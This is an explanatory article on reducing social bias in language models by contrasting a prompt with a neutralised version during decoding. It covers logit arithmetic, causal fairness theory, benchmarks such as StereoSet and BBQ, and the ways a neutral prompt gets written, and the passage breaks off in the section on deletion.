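# Reducing bias in language models by comparing a prompt with a neutral version during decoding

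## What the method does and the background it needs

A language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and decoding is the stage that turns these probabilities into text. One family of techniques aims to reduce social bias at this stage by comparing two prompts. A program runs the same model on the user's prompt and on a second version of it, often one that leaves out the person's gender, race or religion. It then uses the difference between the two sets of probabilities to correct the choice of the next token. These techniques don't require retraining the model.

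In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested for this problem in care records. Rickman took social workers' notes on 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with only the gender changed, and had several models summarise both versions. From the notes on an 84-year-old living alone, Gemma, an open Google model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), wrote that Mr Smith had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". From the same notes with the gender changed, it described Mrs Smith as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Across all the summaries, Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. A care manager who had only the summaries might well visit Mr Smith first. Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from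 Meta, showed no significant gender difference on the same notes, so it makes sense to measure a model's bias before trying to correct it.

### From logits to words

Models work in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. To turn them into probabilities, a function called softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. For a token v with logit z(v):

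p(v) = exp(z(v)) / [sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u]

These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. The decoding program can either always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after dropping the unlikely ones. It then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

Softmax divides every term by the same sum, so the sum cancels when one token is set against another:

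p(a) / p(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b))

This ratio is the odds of a against b. Its logarithm, the log-odds, is the logit of a minus the logit of b. Adding a number c to one token's logit therefore multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(c). Adding 0.69 doubles the odds and subtracting 0.69 halves them. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a summary has reached the words "Mrs Smith is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "independent", "frail" and "unable", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to the logit of "unable" raises its exponential to 2.72 and changes the probabilities to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The odds of "unable" against "independent" rise from 0.14 to 0.37, a factor of 2.72, while the odds of "frail" against "independent"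 stay at 0.37. The probability of "unable" grows by a smaller factor than its odds because the sum in the denominator also grows.

Researchers often report bias in log-odds, which can make it look larger or smaller than it is. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six models built to make quick decisions for other software. The models were asked, among other things, whether a patient on dialysis should have priority for a kidney, with only the patient's stated gender, age and race varied. The widest gender gap in any model was between non-binary people and men, at 0.21 in the log-odds of "yes" against "no". That raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.55, but raises a probability of 0.95 by less than one percentage point. Changing the patient from a man to a woman changed the top answer in only 34 to 110 of 3,150 matched pairs, depending on the model. Where software acts on the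 top answer, a gap of this size matters mainly in close cases.

### The procedure

The details differ from one technique to another, but the comparison with a neutral prompt has five steps.

1. **Choose the attribute.** A protected attribute is a characteristic such as gender, race or religion that should not sway the output in the case at hand. The last words matter, since a patient's sex belongs in an answer about prostate screening. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) presents about 2,500 prompt pairs with a label for whether the demographic detail changes what a correct answer requires. Rickman left out notes that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, because a change of pronouns would no longer have described a comparable situation. It also matters whether a gap comes from the attribute or from a confounder, a third factor that goes along with it.

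2. **Write the comparison prompt.** In the notes on Mrs Smith, "Mrs Smith is an 84-year-old woman" might become "The resident is an 84-year-old person", with every later "she" and "her" changed to match.

3. **Run the model on both prompts.** Each run yields a full set of logits for the next token.

4. **Combine the logits.** For every token, the program computes

   corrected logit = original logit − γ × (original logit − neutral logit)

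The contrast strength γ sets how far the logits move toward the neutral logits. At 0 they are unchanged, at 1 they equal the neutral logits, and above 1 they move past them.

5. **Append the chosen token to both prompts and repeat from step 3.** Both prompts have to receive the same token. If each run continued with its own choice, the two texts would drift apart, and the difference in logits would soon reflect the different wording as well as the attribute.

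Here is the fourth step for the three tokens above, with invented logits for the neutral prompt and γ set to 0.5:

| Token | Original logit | Original probability | Neutral logit | Neutral probability | Corrected logit | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| frail | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| unable | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

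The correction lowers the odds of "independent" against "unable" from 7.4 to 3.3. With greedy decoding, the next word is "independent" in all three columns of probabilities, so the correction has no visible effect on the summary here. With random sampling, "unable" comes up about 16 times in 100 instead of 9.

A drawback of the fifth step is that it may shrink the difference between the two runs. Once the corrected text contains "she", the model can infer the gender from that word in the neutral run too, even though the neutral prompt is still neutral.

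The procedure can use more than two prompts. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) summarises an earlier technique, Counterfactually Aware Fair Inference, that finds the sensitive tokens and swaps them to make alternative prompts. The technique then computes a distribution for each and evens out the next-token probabilities across them.

### Neutral and bias-eliciting prompts

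The correction can move the model's output toward the second prompt or away from it. It moves the output toward a neutral prompt, which is the original prompt with the attribute or the stereotyped context deleted, masked or replaced. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (Xia, 2025) deletes the context that carries the stereotype, and *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) replaces the sensitive words with a placeholder.

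A bias-eliciting prompt keeps the original wording and adds text that encourages the biased behaviour. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, put sentences such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" in front of the input. Tokens that become more probable after such a sentence are suspect, so the program lowers their probability in the original run. The steps are otherwise much the same, except that Schick and colleagues use differences between probabilities instead of the logits in the formula above.

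Comparing a prompt with a neutral version measures the effect of a particular detail in that prompt, so there has to be a detail that someone can find and remove. Xia lists this among the limitations of the approach. For example, if a prompt describes a nurse without mentioning gender and the model continues with "she", there are no gender words to delete, so the two prompts are identical. A bias-eliciting prompt can still work in that case, since it requires only a name or description of the bias, but the result depends on how the model processes the added sentence. And because the person in the prompt stays the same, the comparison gives no direct evidence on whether a man and a woman with the same record would get the same answer.

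### Cost and access

Each token now takes at least two runs of the model, and a technique that compares several groups takes one run for each version of the prompt. This need not double the waiting time, because a graphics processor can handle both prompts in parallel. Fayyazi and colleagues measured an overhead of 10.2% on two models, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with four requests in a batch, and they give 10 to 25% as the typical range. These figures depend on the processor having spare capacity. On a server already fully busy with other users' requests, the second run would displace other work, and the overhead would probably be closer to 100%.

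Access is the harder constraint, because the program needs the model's score for every candidate token at every step and must be able to choose the token itself. Probabilities work in place of logits, because the logarithm of a token's probability differs from its logit only by a constant that is the same for all tokens in that run, and softmax cancels it. The method can't be used with a service that returns only finished text. A service that reports probabilities for only a few top tokens provides incomplete data, since a token near the top under one prompt may be missing from the list under the other. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) says that a whole group of decoding techniques is hard to use with closed services such as GPT-4 because they need token-level logits.

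Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware has all the access the method needs, which helps explain which models researchers have tested. Fayyazi and colleagues mostly used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and Xia used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their results hold for those models but are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems, which are far more capable and were trained differently.

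### What researchers measure as bias

In published results, "bias" means at least three things, and a technique can reduce one without changing another.

Stereotyped content is text that attributes a trait to someone because of their group. It can be polite, as in "Asians are good at math", an example from *StereoSet* by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020). When they ran a sentiment classifier on the stereotypes in their dataset, it rated 59% of them positive or neutral.

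Unequal treatment of matched people means that the output changes when only the person's protected attribute changes. This can happen without any stereotype in the text, as when a model answers "yes" for one patient and "no" for an otherwise identical one. Rickman's summaries are also an example, though they show how the categories overlap, since softer wording about women's illnesses may affect who gets care.

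Toxic language includes insults, threats and obscenity, whether or not they target a group. Schick and colleagues measured it with Perspective API, an automated classifier that scores text for six such attributes. Because the classifier does not cover many relevant biases, including gender bias, they tested for stereotypes separately.

Three English-language test sets recur in this research.

- **StereoSet** measures which of several continuations a model finds more probable. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish", which checks that the model still prefers sense to nonsense. An unbiased model would choose the stereotype over its opposite half the time.
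- **CrowS-Pairs**, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist" and the same sentence with "male". The score is the share of pairs in which the model favours the more stereotyped sentence, and again 50% is ideal.
- **BBQ**, by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, with and without the evidence needed to answer. A girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown", unless a further sentence settles the matter.

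None of these tests can replace another, or replace a test of decisions about matched people. Havinga's study included Jev, a closed decision model from the company TypeSafe AI. In 570 BBQ questions about gender that didn't give enough evidence to identify a person, Jev's top answer never named one, which is a perfect result. But it preferred the stereotyped sentence in at least 64% of StereoSet's gender items. In the yes/no decisions, it gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than it gave men with the same details.

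## Deciding which influence of an attribute to remove

Whether moving toward a neutral prompt improves the output depends on why the model responded to the protected attribute and whether the task required it to. A common explanation of bias is that models learn correlations without regard to their causes. *Causality for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), traces social bias to spurious correlations in the training text. In one of its examples, Llama 3 was asked who "he" refers to in "The physician hired the secretary because he is highly recommended". It chose the physician, although the person recommended must be the secretary, who was hired.

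### A common cause in the training text

Suppose that some of the training text is technical, such as manuals and trade magazines, and the rest is domestic, such as family memoirs and household advice. Technical texts mention more men and more engineers. A model that learns from both will associate men with engineering, even if a person's gender makes no difference to their job within either kind of text. Researchers draw such a situation as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

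gender mentioned ← kind of text → occupation mentioned

The kind of text is a confounder because it affects both gender and occupation. This makes the two correlated even though no arrow runs from gender to occupation. The path that connects them through the kind of text is called a back-door path.

Here is the same story with invented numbers, where the probability is that of "engineer" as the next word in a sentence about someone's job:

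| | Technical texts | Domestic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of men among the people mentioned | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "engineer" for a man | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "engineer" for a woman | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A sentence about a man comes from a technical text 80% of the time, so the model learns a probability of 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.25 for "engineer". A sentence about a woman comes from a technical text 20% of the time, which gives 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10. The model therefore assigns "engineer" two and a half times the probability for a man, even though gender has no effect on occupation in this corpus.

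To find the effect of gender itself, one has to imagine an intervention, which means setting a variable by hand and leaving everything that is not its effect unchanged. The notation is do(gender = man). In the graph, as Chiappa and Gillam (2018) explain in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, an intervention removes the arrow that leads into the variable, here the one from the kind of text to gender. The rest of the graph stays as it was. The back-door adjustment formula computes the result from ordinary frequencies:

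P(engineer | do(man)) = [sum of P(engineer | man, kind) × P(kind) over all kinds of text]

This weights each kind of text by its share of the whole corpus, and no longer by its share of the sentences about men. The result is 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.175 for men, and the same for women. The formula requires a record of the confounder. (Front-door adjustment, which the section on output filters takes up, can do without one under other assumptions.)

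A neutral prompt leaves the gender open. Half the people in this corpus are men, so the model's probability of "engineer" after such a prompt is the average of 0.25 and 0.10, which is again 0.175. With the contrast strength γ at 1, the correction therefore gives exactly the adjusted value, without anyone having to label the texts as technical or domestic.

It works because gender has no effect of its own in this example. Let 80% of the corpus be technical, and let the probability of "engineer" in technical texts be 0.35 for men and 0.15 for women, with everything else as before. For men, the adjusted value is 0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.29. For women it is 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.13. The neutral prompt mixes the genders in the proportions of each kind of text:

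0.80 × (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.15) + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.258

| Person in the prompt | Learned from the corpus | Adjusted | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.332 | 0.29 | 0.258 |
| Woman | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.258 |

The neutral value is four times as far from the women's adjusted value as from the men's, because 68% of the people in this corpus are men and an unspecified person is usually one of them. A neutral prompt can thus default to the majority. Someone who wants to keep the remaining effect of gender would need 0.29 for men and 0.13 for women, but the neutral prompt gives 0.258 for both. If the aim is one value for everybody, the choice of 0.258 still needs a justification, since the plain average of the two adjusted values is 0.21.

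Both examples assume that the model has learned the frequencies in the corpus exactly, and that it treats a missing gender as an average over genders. Real models only approximate their training text, and later training on human feedback changes the probabilities. A placeholder or a word such as "person" also has its own associations. So the output for a neutral prompt is not a reliable estimate of the adjusted value.

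In the examples, the kind of text is also unclear from the prompt. If the prompt clearly comes from an engineering manual, the first model gives "engineer" a probability of 0.30 for both men and women, and there is nothing to correct. This kind of confounding should therefore matter most in short prompts with little context, which many bias tests use.

### Measuring a response and judging it

Papers often use the word "causal" for two different questions. One is how strongly a model responds to a word in its prompt. The other is whether that response reflects a mere association in the training text.

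Confounding does not prevent us from answering the first question. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) uses smoking to explain what an intervention achieves. People who smoke may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their risk of cancer. Assigning smoking at random would break the link between smoking and those other differences, so any remaining difference in cancer rates would be an effect of smoking. Editing a prompt isolates the effect even better, because the program changes only the chosen word and runs the same model on both versions, so nothing else in the input differs.

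In the first example above, swapping a man for a woman lowers the probability of "engineer" from 0.25 to 0.10. This drop of 0.15 is the true causal effect of the edit on the model. Adjusting it for the kind of text would give zero, which is correct for the effect of gender on occupation in the corpus but wrong as a description of the model. (A researcher who compares logs of real conversations about men and women, without editing them, does face confounding, since the two sets of users may have asked about different things.)

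The graph of the corpus helps with the second question, but it can't settle what to remove. In the second example, the model's gap between men and women is 0.232. Adjusting for the mix of texts reduces it to 0.16, so about a third of the gap comes from that mix. The rest reflects a real difference within technical texts, but employers turning women away could have caused that difference. A pattern can have a real cause and still be a bad guide to one woman's abilities. Someone has to decide, based on the task, whether the output should reflect it. A summary of past employment statistics should probably mention it, but a reference letter should not.

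### Selection instead of a common cause

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Fairness*, reject the common-cause story for stereotypes about occupations. In their account, neither a direct effect nor a shared cause links gender with being a CEO or a secretary in the training data. The link comes from selection. Out of all the text that people might have written, historical bias made it likelier that some combinations would reach the corpus than others. In the graph, the arrows now run from gender and occupation into a variable S that records whether a text got in:

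gender → S ← occupation

The authors illustrate the effect with hospital data. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can appear correlated among inpatients, because a hospital admits only people with at least one symptom.

Selection can also bias the neutral prompt. For example, suppose there are 100 possible sentences, 25 for each combination of a man or a woman with the job of CEO or secretary. If 20 of the sentences about female CEOs never reach the corpus, the model learns that a man is a CEO with probability 0.50 (25 of 50) and a woman with probability 0.17 (5 of 30). The neutral value is 0.375 (30 of 80). Before selection, the probability was 0.50 for both, so moving toward the neutral value improves the answer for women and makes it worse for men. There is no confounder to adjust for, so a better correction would require knowing what is missing from the corpus.

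Li and colleagues draw a second graph for what happens inside the model. In this graph, the decision depends on two internal representations, one of the facts of the case without social information and one of text that explicitly mentions the social category. Gender can influence the decision through either. It can do so through the facts because they include people and situations, such as nurses or hospital wards, that the model already associates with a gender.

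They propose three prompting strategies, one for each dependence they want to break:

- **Point the model to the facts.** The prompt first establishes which of two gender-free versions of a sentence describes the likelier event.
- **Counter the selection.** The prompt adds an assumption, such as that men and women are equally common among drivers and teachers.
- **Discourage use of the category.** The prompt tells the model not to answer from gender information.

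Li and colleagues prove that the decision is independent of the social category if all three conditions hold inside the model. Their proof assumes a well-trained model that properly takes the prompt into account. Users can't observe the representations that the conditions concern, so the theorem describes what a prompt should achieve but doesn't show that a particular prompt achieves it. For the same reason, Li and colleagues say that a prompt is not an intervention on the model's internal representations, though an edit can still be called an intervention on the input.

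They tested a combination of the first two strategies on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. On the harder half, which requires knowledge of the world, GPT-4's accuracy on sentences that contradict a stereotype rose from 82.5% to 94.6%. The gap in accuracy between these sentences and those that fit a stereotype fell from 15.5 percentage points to 2.2. For Claude 2 the gap fell from 24.6 points to 1.1, but largely because accuracy on the stereotypical sentences dropped from 92.1% to 75.2%. Both models date from 2023, and their successors are far more capable.

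In a further test with neither strategy, GPT-4 got 26.9% of the counter-stereotypical sentences wrong even though it had answered the gender-free version correctly. Telling it that both jobs were equally male and female only lowered this to 25.8%, while giving it its own gender-free answer lowered it to 5.3%. Most of the improvement came from the gender-free question, which is encouraging for methods that use a neutral prompt. The results also suggest that a model can't easily ignore a skewed corpus when told to.

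### Direct and indirect effects

An attribute can affect an outcome in several ways, and a correction may remove only some of them. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) discuss in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, women were accepted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher one, but more women had applied to departments that had few places relative to the number of applicants.

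In a causal graph, one arrow goes straight from sex to admission, and a second route goes from sex to choice of department and from there to admission. The total effect of sex is the change in the outcome when sex changes and all its consequences follow. Chiappa and Gillam split it with a hybrid case, an applicant whose sex is female on the direct route but whose department is the one she would have chosen as a man:

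direct effect = outcome(woman, man's choice) − outcome(man, man's choice)

indirect effect = outcome(woman, woman's choice) − outcome(woman, man's choice)

The two add up to the total effect. These are averages over applicants. A controlled direct effect is simpler because every applicant is assigned to the same department, say mathematics, and only the sex on the form changes.

In a prompt, the other route often runs through a proxy, which is text such as a name, school or hobby from which the attribute can be guessed. Suppose a model rates job applications and gives the following probabilities of an interview:

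| Name | Hobby | Probability of an interview |
|---|---|---|
| James | rugby | 0.55 |
| James | netball | 0.46 |
| Emma | netball | 0.40 |

Mostly women play netball. Changing James with rugby to Emma with netball lowers the result by 0.15, of which 0.09 comes from the hobby and 0.06 from the name. A program that replaces "Emma" with "the candidate" but leaves "netball" in place targets only the 0.06 from the name. Netball still influences both runs, so its effect largely cancels out in the difference between them. Its influence could even grow in the neutral run, because a model that no longer has the name may infer the gender from the hobby. Fayyazi and colleagues accept this limit. Their technique controls the spans and proxies that someone has located, and they don't present it as a detector of implicit bias.

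An attribute can also influence the output indirectly, through the part of the answer already written. Both runs share the tokens generated so far, so the comparison at each step measures a controlled direct effect, with those tokens held fixed. For example, the notes on Mrs Smith might lead the model to begin with "She is independent and", where notes on a man would have led to "He is frail and". The original and neutral runs then both continue from "independent", and both will favour "manages well at home". Their logits will be almost the same, although her gender is the reason the sentence is going this way. Fayyazi and colleagues point out that the check applies again at every later step, even after a biased beginning. It catches new influence from the prompt, but it doesn't undo bias already in the answer.

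Subtracting logits also assumes that the attribute's influence is additive on the log-odds scale, unless γ is 0 or 1. The formula treats the original logit as the neutral logit plus a contribution from the attribute, and scales that contribution up or down. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that the corrected log-odds lie on a straight line between those of the two runs, but this is true for any two sets of logits, so it isn't evidence about how a model uses gender.

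The assumption fails for the confounded corpus. There, changing the gender changes the weights of technical and domestic texts, and such mixtures add up in probabilities. If a word has a probability of 0.10 in one run and 0.001 in the other, the midpoint on the probability scale is about 0.05, but the formula with γ at 0.5 gives about 0.01 (counting all other words as a single alternative). Removing half the bias therefore means very different things on the probability scale and on the formula's scale, especially for rare words.

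### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the idea of removing an attribute's influence into a definition. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. Formally, for an individual with attribute a and other observed features x,

P(Ŷ[A ← a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A ← a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

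for every decision y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ is the decision, and the square brackets mean that someone has set the attribute A by intervention. The condition after the bar is the same on both sides because both concern the same person.

Checking whether a decision satisfies the definition requires a causal model. One first uses what is known about the person to infer their background variables, which the attribute does not affect. One then changes the attribute and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the features x. A simple way to satisfy the definition is to base the decision only on variables that the attribute does not affect.

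Counterfactual fairness is stricter than equal treatment on average. If a system strongly favoured half the women because of their gender and penalised the other half as strongly, the average effect could be zero, but each decision would violate the definition. Averaging over many prompt pairs can hide the same pattern.

Leaving the attribute out of a prediction may not make it fairer. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges that group. An insurer that knows the driver's race can set a fairer price, because it can allow for the group's taste in cars when it estimates how aggressive the driver is. Kusner and colleagues show that,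 in a linear model, ordinary regression on both colour and race makes this adjustment.

Something similar could happen with a neutral prompt. A CV may cite maternity leave to explain a year without work. If the program deletes the words that reveal the applicant's sex, the year becomes an unexplained gap, and the neutral version may get a worse rating than the original.

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The typical error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. Two predictors built to be counterfactually fair were slightly less accurate, with errors of 0.918 and 0.929. When the researchers simulated changing a student's race, predictions made without race and sex as inputs still shifted. The approach depends on the causal model being right, and they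 say that such models contain assumptions that even experiments on every variable could not test.

Techniques that compare prompts use the terms of counterfactual fairness but require less. Fayyazi and colleagues treat the text so far as the "individual" and require the next-token distribution to stay stable when a placeholder replaces the sensitive words. No one works out how the rest of the prompt would have read if the person had belonged to another group. Stability under this particular edit is easier to check than counterfactual fairness, but it is a weaker requirement.

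Counterfactual fairness also treats every influence of the attribute as unfair, including its influence through choice of department at Berkeley. Chiappa and Gillam consider that influence fair, and they propose a path-specific version, in which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to compute this counterfactual for any set of paths by going through the graph from causes to effects, passing on the changed attribute along the chosen paths and the actual attribute along all others. Choosing every path gives counterfactual fairness again.

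In Chiappa and Gillam's linear example, the attribute A affects the decision Y directly and through two further variables, M and L, where M also affects L. They count the direct effect and the effect of A on M as unfair. The amount to remove is then

(A on Y) + (A on M) × [(M on Y) + (M on L) × (L on Y)]

where each bracketed pair stands for the strength of one arrow. The effect of A on L that does not pass through M remains. Subtracting this amount from the prediction keeps whatever else M and L reveal about the person, which a method that drops both variables would lose. This resembles the subtraction of logits, with one difference. Chiappa and Gillam have a number for each arrow, whereas a comparison of two prompts gives only a single difference for the whole edit.

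Researchers disagree about how much the causal language adds. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, meaning that its decisions have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt also argues that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. On several datasets, two simple benchmarks beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. The two can differ when the attribute is correlated with the background variables, for instance because of how people entered the dataset. A decision based only on those variables is then counterfactually fair but may still favour one group. If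 prompts about men and women get "yes" at equal rates across a thousand applications, that doesn't show that a given woman would have got the same answer as a man with her record.

### Whether anyone can change only race or sex

All these definitions assume that a person's race or sex could change while the things it doesn't cause stay fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this misunderstands what such categories are. A causal graph requires modularity, which means that someone could alter one arrow without disturbing the others. They compare sex with religion. Going to Sunday Mass is part of what makes someone a Catholic, so the relation is constitutive rather than causal, just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. If a graph showed "Catholic" as a cause of going to Mass, modularity would have the absurd implication that all Catholics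 could attend a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex and the choice of a department. In their view, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of the social meaning of being a man or a woman, so a "direct effect of sex" that excludes such expectations would concern something other than sex as people know it. They would rather have researchers describe what makes up a category and then argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong.

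Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion through theories of race. They argue that if races do not exist, there is nothing to change, and if race is a product of history and power, nobody can change it for one individual and leave the rest alone. The counterfactual fits only if race is a bodily trait, a view they regard as scientifically outdated. They also argue that a sentence such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have got in" has no definite truth value until someone decides which alternative Nora to imagine. They want designers who use counterfactuals to state what they take race to be, what they hold fixed, and why.

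Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, changing the names on job applications alters how an employer perceives the applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race either. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view in causal inference now defines the effect of race as the effect of its perception. They note that researchers commonly equate this effect with unlawful discrimination, so such studies could decide claims in court.

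Weinberger offers an account that fits prompts closely. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers received CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The result is informative only because employers treat the name as a signal of race. So the experiment manipulates a signal, and nobody has to imagine an applicant who has lived a different life. This account also avoids Weinberger's objection to the perception account, which is that it depends on who on the hiring committee perceived what. Whether a detail counts as a signal of race, rather than of class or age, is partly a sociological and moral question.

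Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, answer the modularity problem by putting race and its constituents on different levels. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red, which pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Changing the object from red to blue requires changing crimson to some shade of blue, but red is still a cause of the pecking. On this view, race is a summary of lower-level features, and it causes an outcome if changing race by changing those features changes the outcome. The summary is sound when different ways of making the same change in race have the same or nearly the same effect on the outcome.

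That last condition suggests a test for prompts. A program can change a person's gender through the first name, the title, the pronouns or an explicit statement. If all of these changes shift the output by a similar amount, it is reasonable to call the shift the effect of gender on this model. If only changing the first name shifts the output, the model may be responding to something else about the name, and a report should describe the shift as the effect of changing the name.

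*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) instead keeps the attribute fixed and looks for different starting conditions that would explain a different outcome for the same person. For the care notes, this would mean leaving Mrs Smith a woman and finding out how much worse her recorded mobility must be before the summary calls her "unable". Doing the same for Mr Smith would show whether the model applies a different threshold to each of them.

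A program can swap one name for another in a prompt and change nothing else in the text, so the objection doesn't invalidate the measurement. It does undermine the belief that there is one correct neutral version. Mossé and colleagues mention a CV with the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. Replacing only the name leaves a strong signal of race in the text, while replacing the university as well changes the applicant's education. Each edit measures something different, and choosing between them is a judgement about fairness.

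### Influence that should stay

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has sudden, severe pain in her lower abdomen, and a doctor asks a model what to rule out first. One dangerous possibility is a pregnancy outside the womb, so the answer should mention a pregnancy test. The model is less likely to mention the test if given the neutral version, "a 30-year-old person", because about half of such people can't be pregnant. Moving the output toward the neutral version therefore makes the answer worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge such cases and call the influence of gender in them a neutral dependence, as opposed to an objectionable one. Kasirzadeh and Smart note, without endorsing the practice, that medicine and public health use race and gender in research and in allocating resources.

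The same word can have a good and a bad influence at once. For example, "woman" might raise the logit of "ectopic", as in ectopic pregnancy, by 1.2 compared with "person", and raise the logit of "anxiety" by the same amount because of a stereotype that women's pain is emotional. The logit of "appendicitis" stays the same. With γ at 0.5, the correction subtracts 0.6 from the logits of both "ectopic" and "anxiety", so the odds of each relative to "appendicitis" fall by 45%, because the formula has no term that distinguishes the good influence from the bad one.

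A path-specific correction would keep the first influence and remove the second. Chiappa and Gillam can do this for admissions because the department is a separate variable in the data. In the prompt, both influences start from the same word. Rewriting the prompt to say "a 30-year-old person who could be pregnant" keeps the medical fact but also reveals the patient's sex, so the stereotype can still affect the answer through this proxy. For a question like this, it is better to leave the prompt unchanged and address the stereotype by other means.

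Anyone who applies a correction should therefore first write down which influence it is meant to remove. For the care summaries, the statement might read: "In notes without a sex-specific condition, the person's title, first name and pronouns should not change how the summary describes their health or their need for help. Illnesses, living arrangements and hobbies may influence the summary, even where they differ between men and women." The programmer can use this statement to decide which words to replace, and the tester can use it to decide which pairs to compare. A social worker can also dispute it, for example by objecting that the notes themselves describe men's and women's illnesses in different terms.

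## Writing the neutral prompt

Once it is clear which influence to remove, someone has to write the neutral prompt or program a computer to do it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to comment on candidates for promotion, and a prompt contains the sentence "Although mothers often turn down night shifts, Maria has run the ward for two years and wants her manager's job." There are four common ways to neutralise it:

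| Method | Result | What it keeps | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the stereotyped context | "Maria has run the ward for two years and wants her manager's job." | Natural English and the facts about Maria | The length of the prompt. The name and "her" still reveal her sex. |
| Mask the attribute | "Although [MASK] often turn down night shifts, [MASK] has run the ward for two years and wants [MASK] manager's job." | All other words, in the same order | The grammar, and who is who |
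| Swap in another group | "Although fathers often turn down night shifts, Mario has run the ward for two years and wants his manager's job." | Natural English and the structure of the sentence | The model's associations with men replace those with women. |
| Have a model rewrite it | "The candidate has run the ward for two years and wants the manager's job." | Natural English and most of the facts | Possibly other details, here whose manager it is |

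### Deleting, swapping and rewriting

Xia tested deletion on StereoSet items, arranged so that the stereotyped context came before the question and a program could cut it off. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the stereotyped answer 61.5% of the time with the context. Without it, the model chose the stereotyped answer 18.5% of the time and the opposite of the stereotype 77.3% of the time. Excluding unrelated answers, the stereotype's share was 63% with the context and 19% without it, so the shorter prompt was further than the original from StereoSet's ideal of an even split. Xia nevertheless treats 18.5% as the model's unbiased performance.

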